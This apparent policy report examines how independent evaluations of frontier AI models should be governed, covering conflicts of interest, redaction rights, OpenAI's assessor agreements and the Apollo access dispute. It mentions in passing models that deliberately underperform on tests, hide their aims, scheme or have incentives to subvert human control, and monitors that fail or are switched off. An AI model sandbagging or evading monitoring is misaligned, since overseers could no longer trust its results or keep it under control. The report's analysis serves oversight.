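Gilman's promise of confidentiality was the safeguard that failed. The expert network barred the two men from discussing the drug but relied on them to say what their calls were about. Rules on ties to competitors would not have helped, because SAC was an investor in the sponsors, not a competitor. A ban on paid conversations with investors would have been more useful. AI evaluators should be subject to a similar ban, since a hedge fund would pay well to talk to someone who has just tested an unreleased model.

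Limiting what Gilman, the committee's chairman, saw worked for a while. The leak became far more valuable when the companies also chose him to present the results, which required him to see them in full. Choosing a different presenter would have kept the full results from him, though that presenter could also have leaked them.

### Orexigen's early announcement

In the Orexigen case, the sponsor itself released the data. In a trial of about 8,900 people, the company was testing whether its weight-loss drug Contrave increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The FDA needed early evidence on this risk before approving the drug, so it accepted an analysis after a quarter of the expected events had occurred. Orexigen therefore had a legitimate reason to obtain interim results, on the understanding that it would keep them confidential.

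Thirty-five people taking Contrave had suffered one of these events, compared with 59 taking a placebo, an apparent reduction in risk of about 41%. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014. After including the figures in a patent application, Orexigen made them public in a filing for investors in March 2015, and its shares rose sharply.

By the time half the expected events had occurred, there had been 90 among people taking Contrave and 102 among those taking the placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second batch included 55 events in the Contrave group and 43 in the placebo group, so the apparent benefit had mostly disappeared. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it because the release had compromised it. Orexigen agreed in May 2015, and the trial ended without answering the question it was designed to answer.

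The safeguard that failed in this case was the barrier between the people at Orexigen who needed the interim results and those who could use them for other purposes. The FDA's 2006 guidance advises a sponsor with a compelling need for interim information to ask written questions, preferably with yes-or-no answers, and to share the answers only with employees who need them. The regulator needed the figures to judge the drug. Most people at Orexigen needed to know only whether the trial had ruled out the level of risk that would prevent approval, and a "yes" would have been much less useful than the figures in a patent application.

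An AI developer could do something similar. If A announced that early tests had found no dangerous hacking ability when the evaluators had finished only a quarter of the testing, the announcement could mislead customers and pressure the evaluators to agree.

### A committee for a model evaluation

Suppose A wants to release a model in two months, and the main questions are whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and whether A's monitoring would catch it misbehaving. A comparable committee could have three members, the smallest number the FDA envisages for a trial. In place of the statistician, two analysts would run the tests, read A's monitoring records and write a closed report. The members could ask to see any of the material the report is based on.

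These five people would be the only outsiders to see A's secrets. None would have a tie to any frontier developer or serve on another developer's committee. In the earlier example of 40 experts, the 15 without ties could staff three such committees.

At the open session, A's engineers could explain how the model works and point out faulty tests. They would hear how many tests were finished, but not the scores. After they left, the committee would discuss the closed report and choose one of four verdicts:

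| Verdict | What A receives | What everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Verdict and confidence | The same |
| Release after changes | Also the minimum detail needed to make them | Verdict, confidence and the general subject of the changes |
| Do not release yet | Also a description of the danger, without the test questions | Verdict and confidence |
| Unable to judge | A list of what was missing | Verdict, and as much of the list as reveals no secret |

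"High" confidence would mean that the members put the chance of being wrong below 5%, "moderate" from 5% to 20%, and "low" above 20%.

The comparison with a drug trial is imperfect, because developer A already knows its own model better than the committee does. The committee has to keep the test questions and partial scores from A, and keep A's secrets from everyone else.

The two leaks suggest further rules. Members and analysts would take no money from investors and trade no shares in AI companies. A would agree not to announce partial results. The committee would release its verdict to everyone at once, because the verdict could move share prices. As in a trial, A would make the final decision, but would have to agree in advance that the committee could publish a verdict A had ignored.

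Results are more likely to leak under this arrangement than if a team of three worked alone. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, as in the rotation example, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five people and 6% with three. However, the arrangement would let people who did not run the tests judge the results.

### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

A drug trial has an agreed measure of success and a comparison group, but nobody has agreed how capable a model must be before its developer should hold it back. The committee could start with whatever limit A has already promised to respect. Suppose A has said it will delay any model that can complete half of a class of hacking tasks. The charter would fix the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts before testing began, so Karl could not have kept improving the tools until A's model reached the limit.

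If the model completed 17 of 40 tasks, there would be roughly one chance in six that its true success rate was above the 50% limit, assuming that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. The committee could report with moderate confidence that the model is below the limit. If the model completed 85 of 200 tasks, which is also 42.5%, the chance would be under 2%, and the committee could report the same conclusion with high confidence. These figures account only for luck in the choice of tasks. The committee would have to lower its confidence if it suspected that the tasks were unrealistic or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

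The charter also has to limit how often A can resubmit a model, because repeated attempts make it more likely to pass by luck. Stopping boundaries solve the same problem in drug trials. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing. If A submits it five times with trivial changes, its chance of passing at least once rises to 41%, assuming the attempts are independent. To keep the overall chance at 10%, the committee would need a stricter test that such a model has only about a 2% chance of passing on each attempt.

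The committee can judge whether A has kept its promise, but the promise may be too weak, since none of this shows that 50% is the right limit. For a broader question, such as whether a model might hide its aims, there may be no number to set in advance. The members would then have to rely on their own judgment, as they sometimes do in medicine, and would often have to report low confidence.

### When the developer supplies the data

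The committee can judge only the data it receives. Drug committees also depend on the sponsor, but the hospitals treating the patients produce much of the data, and other specialists often check the main outcomes without knowing who got the drug. The FDA can also ask for the data sets afterwards. A owns the model, the computers and the monitoring records, so it has more opportunity to leave something out. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents, they reportedly received data on only one week of activity.

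It would help if the analysts chose the records themselves. Suppose 20 of A's 10,000 agent transcripts show serious misbehaviour. If A removes those 20 before handing over the rest, the analysts will find none of the misbehaviour. If they instead pick 500 at random from the original 10,000, there is a 64% chance that the sample will include at least one of the 20. They could improve their chances by reading more transcripts or having an AI model search all 10,000.

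A could still keep some activity out of the records. The analysts could check for this by running a few test agents and confirming that every action appears. If A refused them access, the committee should say that it was unable to judge. Without that option, members may feel they have to approve a model when they find nothing wrong in incomplete records.

### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

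The public would have to trust the committee's verdict without seeing the evidence. Patients and doctors also trust a monitoring committee this way during a clinical trial, but only until the trial ends, when the regulator can examine the full results. A's training methods might stay secret for years, so the evidence behind the verdict might never become public.

The charter could set a date for others to review the committee's work. For instance, the analysts could seal the closed report and its supporting records, and a second group with no ties to competing developers could open them after two years, when many of the secrets would have lost much of their value. That would be too late to stop a bad release, but the members would know that others would read their reasoning. In the meantime, the committee could publish its charter, its members' names, ties and votes, and every refusal of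 access.

People could also compare the verdicts with what later happened. If "high" confidence means less than a 5% chance of error, 20 such verdicts should include about one mistake at most. Four or more would suggest that the committee was overconfident, because that would happen less than 2% of the time even if every verdict had a full 5% chance of being wrong. This check works better for models the committee approved than for those it held back, because nobody would find out what an unreleased model might have done. The record would also take years to build, and the worst dangers may be too rare to appear in it.

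A verdict alone is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that A could safely publish. Even after heavy redaction, METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave readers a central estimate and a range they could dispute. It makes more sense to use a committee only for material that must stay secret, such as the evidence Anthropic removed, and to publish the committee's verdict alongside an ordinary report on everything else.

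## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and who controls the report

The company whose model is being tested usually chooses the evaluators, may pay them, decides what they can see and reviews what they write. The sponsor of a drug trial also appoints and pays the members of the committee that oversees it. That is tolerable mainly because a regulator can examine the data afterwards and refuse the drug, a check that most AI evaluations lack.

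Rules about personal ties don't limit any of these powers. Suppose Farah owns no shares, has no friends in the industry and never wants to work for a developer. A can still get a flattering report without influencing her.

### How a company can tilt the record without biasing anyone

A developer may be able to make a warning less likely just by choosing the evaluator. Suppose five organisations are qualified to test developer A's model, and all are honest but some are more thorough than others. If the model has a serious flaw, their chances of finding and reporting it are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. A random choice gives a 70% chance of a warning, but if A knows their records and picks the least thorough, the chance falls to 50%. A might have a respectable reason for its choice, since the most thorough organisation may also raise more false alarms, but outsiders can't tell whether that was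 the reason.

Payment adds pressure on whoever A picks. OpenAI promises that its payments to assessors never depend on the results, but this promise covers only the current fee, not whether the assessor is hired again. If Farah's employer earns $500,000 from each assessment, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 80% to 50%, the expected cost of writing that report is $150,000. Refusing the fee removes this loss, though the organisation may still need A's permission to do its next study.

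The developer whose model is tested can also edit what the public sees. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings, provided the public still learned its purpose and dates. They think this might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but would also let them hide bad results. Readers could then be badly misled even if every published report were accurate. Suppose four of ten assessments are critical, and developers block three of those four. Readers would see seven reports, one of them critical, and conclude that about 14% of assessments find serious problems, when the true figure is 40%.

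### Comment, redaction and approval

A developer's rights over a report can range from a chance to point out mistakes to a veto. OpenAI's contracts for remote testing were near the strong end. The sample clauses it published in November 2025 required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They treated the evaluators' work product as OpenAI's confidential information, along with the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. An evaluator who found a danger in a model that OpenAI then shelved could not have published the finding without permission. The contract's terms were also confidential, so the evaluator might not have been free to tell readers why the finding was withheld. OpenAI did approve several reports under this system, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

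METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. This right was very broad because nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public.

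In September, Dario Amodei proposed narrower terms for Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, these would let the company remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The terms sound much stricter than OpenAI's, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot in practice, probably including the evidence Anthropic took out of METR's November report.

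The ban on removing unfavourable findings is also hard to enforce unless someone outside the company can read the passage and decide whether it may be removed, because the ban depends on the company's motive. If evaluators discover that A's monitoring fails at weekends, the finding is both embarrassing to A and useful to an attacker. A could remove it to avoid embarrassment and claim that it did so for security.

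### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover all of these points, but in more detail for some assessors than for others. Alongside the agreements, OpenAI published common protocols on scope, security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest (including cooling-off periods) and publication.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
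| Duration | Four months | Unclear; a second assessment may follow | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Models' internals during training |
| Payment | Unclear | METR takes no fees from developers | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
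| OpenAI's approval of staff | Unclear | Unclear | Required | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Common protocols | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Common protocols |
| Unreleased models | Included | Checkpoints from the training run | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results on it | Models still in training |
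| Use of employees' conversations | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently | Common protocols | Common protocols | Common protocols |
| Appeals | Common protocols | Common protocols | To executives, then to a board committee | Common protocols |

METR has the most freedom within its agreed scope. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities for the training run it examines and decide which searches and experiments to try. But OpenAI and METR have agreed to examine only one run in the first phase.

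Transluce's terms are the most detailed. It keeps editorial control of its report and will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which is outside OpenAI's management, will receive the whole report without redactions.

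Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it may not be outside OpenAI. Transluce's own conflict-of-interest policy treats the OpenAI Foundation as an affiliate under substantially the same control as the company. A final appeal to the Foundation's board is better than one to the team under examination, but weaker than one to a regulator or an arbitrator whom both sides have chosen.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be more serious than the redactions. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception in its released models but miss it in a more capable model that only its staff use. Transluce could report only the first result, and readers would overestimate the tests. Apollo Research's main argument for working inside companies was that some of the worst risks arise while a model is still internal.

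Apollo's terms include an unusual limit on what it can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it in a "developer attestation" or Apollo finds independent evidence. The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But asking for confirmation may reveal to OpenAI who talked, particularly when only a few people could have known about the monitor.

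Apollo Research also has previous experience with the work it is judging. It presents the pilot as a continuation of joint projects in which it stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience is presumably a large part of why OpenAI chose Apollo, but it may also make Apollo slow to notice faults that its earlier tests missed, much as Farah would be after approving the same checks for three years.

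### What "employee-like" access would have meant

In September Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Amodei had offered to host a review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment staff. Neither promise meant evaluators could read everything, since most employees can't. Charnock and colleagues use a sensible standard, the access of a senior alignment researcher or of someone who does similar risk assessments inside the company.

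By that standard, the November agreements fall well short. An internal investigator who found something odd in a training record could message the engineer responsible, read what colleagues had written about it at the time and trace it to another system. NPR reports that Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks her manager is hiding a problem would be especially unlikely to use that channel. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who pointed out that nobody can read OpenAI's internal messages, told NPR that employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

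OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has a fair point that this work is new. No standards for it exist, nobody forced the company to begin, and opening everything on the first day would carry a large risk of losing secrets it couldn't recover. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the programme exists and calls the assessors credible, but he insists that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He says OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its obligations under the White House Accord, without mentioning that commitment.

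The approved list is at least well defined, a benefit its critics overlook. An engineer on it knows that OpenAI has permitted her to talk. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, asked for well-defined internal procedures because employees no longer knew what they could safely tell outsiders. But the three wanted clear rules to protect close collaboration, and the list allows rather little of it.

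### The dispute with Apollo

Less than a month after the announcement, Apollo said publicly that its access was too narrow. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

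OpenAI's announcement had listed four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected" models, checkpoints and records. One part of one model's training might count as "selected" on a very literal reading. But it could hardly support even the first claim, because an incentive might come from another part of the training, and it would provide no evidence of how models behave when staff use them.

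Chen's word "initial" may explain some of the gap, since Apollo planned to work in two stages and OpenAI may have meant to widen access later. But in a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims and less than the announcement had promised. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Talks were continuing in early December, so OpenAI could still resolve the matter by giving Apollo more access.

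The episode shows the value of an evaluator's right to describe its own working conditions. Apollo Research calls this a "meta-transparency" right and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Under the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 sample contract, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and withdrawing. Instead, the public learned of the problem while there was still time to fix it. Chen's reply also shows the risk of speaking up, since Apollo was criticising the company that was deciding that same week how much Apollo could see.

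If access stays as narrow as Meinke says, Apollo's six evaluators could report on only one part of one model's training, even if they were all scrupulous and had no conflicts of interest.

### Letting someone else choose

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, has suggested a clearinghouse to stand between developers and evaluators. In a simple version, A would apply to the clearinghouse, which would pick a qualified organisation and bill A. The clearinghouse could keep an up-to-date register of every evaluator's shareholdings, past jobs and assignments, and avoid sending A someone who had just spent three months at B.

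This stops A from picking the gentlest of the five organisations, but A has one good reason to want a say. It cares more than anyone else about keeping its secrets from B, so it will look hard for ties between the organisations and B. An unlimited veto would let A choose the evaluator again, but a single veto does less damage. Suppose the clearinghouse draws three of the five names at random, A strikes one out, and the clearinghouse draws the evaluator from the remaining two. If A always strikes out the most thorough of the three, a serious flaw has a 62.5% chance of leading to a warning, compared with 70% under a pure lottery and 50% when A chooses freely. Requiring A to name the tie it objects to would bring the figure closer to 70%, because the most thorough organisation will not always have one.

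A clearinghouse can't make A give evaluators access, though. It would also have a lot of power over a small field, and developers would want to influence whoever ran it. Five organisations are enough for a lottery, but if only two can examine a model's internals and one of them is busy, the clearinghouse can only pick the other.

A pooled fund would address only how evaluators are paid. Each developer would contribute, perhaps according to its revenue, and trustees would pay evaluators from the fund. Farah's employer would no longer lose A's next fee by writing a harsh report, provided A couldn't cut its contribution in response. A would therefore have to commit its money for several years at a time. If A supplied a third of the fund and could leave whenever it liked, the trustees would worry about offending it.

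Pooled funding also changes the evaluator's incentives. An evaluator paid by A alone has a reason to be lenient to A. One paid by A, B and the rest has little reason to favor any of them, but she does have a reason not to publish anything that would discredit the whole industry. Pooling is therefore better suited to comparisons between companies, such as which of two has the better monitoring, than to the question of whether anyone should be training such models.

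### Government evaluators

Unlike a fund or a clearinghouse, a government can compel access. It also has its own money and can prosecute staff who leak. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the American government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has pointed to arrangements like the one with Apollo as the alternative. The shortage of expertise is real, since governments recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. But the argument holds only if evaluators in such arrangements get enough access to do the job, and the dispute with Apollo casts doubt on that.

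An evaluator that is independent of the companies may still answer to politicians. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the US government's centre for testing AI models were reporting to the White House. Such a reporting line doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but it does put the evaluators under people with interests of their own. An administration may want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, or want to reward a company that has supported it and embarrass one that hasn't. Either motive could bias a comparison between A and B, even if no official owned shares in either.

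Many countries protect their financial regulators and statistical offices from political pressure by appointing the heads for fixed terms and setting publication dates in advance, so that a minister can't delay bad news. An AI testing centre could do the same and record any contact with political officials about a particular evaluation. It would still need a way to report to the White House, because a model that can break into power stations concerns political officials as well as scientists. But it should report results only after the evaluators have settled them.

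Governments could also share the work with private evaluators. A public body could choose the evaluator, settle disputes about redaction and hold the unredacted report, while METR or Apollo did the testing. This body would need far fewer specialists than one that ran every test, and appeals would no longer end with the developer's own board. Charnock and colleagues similarly want evaluators to be able to take the most serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails.

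### Rivals testing each other

Competing developers have testing skills that others lack. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in simulated high-stakes situations designed to show how a model behaves under pressure. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic compared notes because designing such scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space".

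In an exchange like this, everyone on the testing side works for a competitor. Anthropic still rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than one of its own Claude models, though a competitor might be expected to judge harshly. This was one exercise between two companies that each knew the other was writing about them, so it can't show that rivals are fair in general. It is consistent with the evidence from the FDA's committees, where advisers with ties to a competitor were not harsher either.

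Competing developers can reasonably test each other's released models, because testing a model's answers reveals little that a customer couldn't find out. But no company would let a competitor's engineers read its training records or work in its offices for four months. Mutual testing can therefore add to what Apollo and METR do, and might catch things they miss, but it can't replace embedded work. It also excludes smaller developers, because a company that nobody regards as a serious competitor has nothing to offer in exchange.

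### What the law and the White House Accord require

Legal duties so far cover whether a company uses outside evaluators much more than who chooses them. Under the EU's code of practice, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, signatories are expected to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The word "independent" somewhat limits whom a signatory can use, but the signatory is still responsible for arranging the evaluation and so ordinarily chooses the evaluator.

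Illinois goes further in one respect, because its duty is statutory and recurs every year. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law. Because the developer retains the auditor, it also selects and pays it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the section's requirements, not what its models can do, so a developer might pass by following a weak framework.

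The White House Accord is voluntary, but it has the nearest deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards that the auditors will use to assess the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

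The order matters because early contracts tend to become the pattern for later ones. If OpenAI counts its November assessors towards the commitment, the dispute over Apollo's scope becomes a dispute about whether OpenAI, one of six signatories, has kept its word. The standards due in January concern companies' controls and may not mention auditors' independence. They could still do some good with little effort by requiring each company to publish its contract with the auditor, with secrets removed. Readers would then know who chose the auditor, who could refuse its staff, what it was paid and who had final control over its report.
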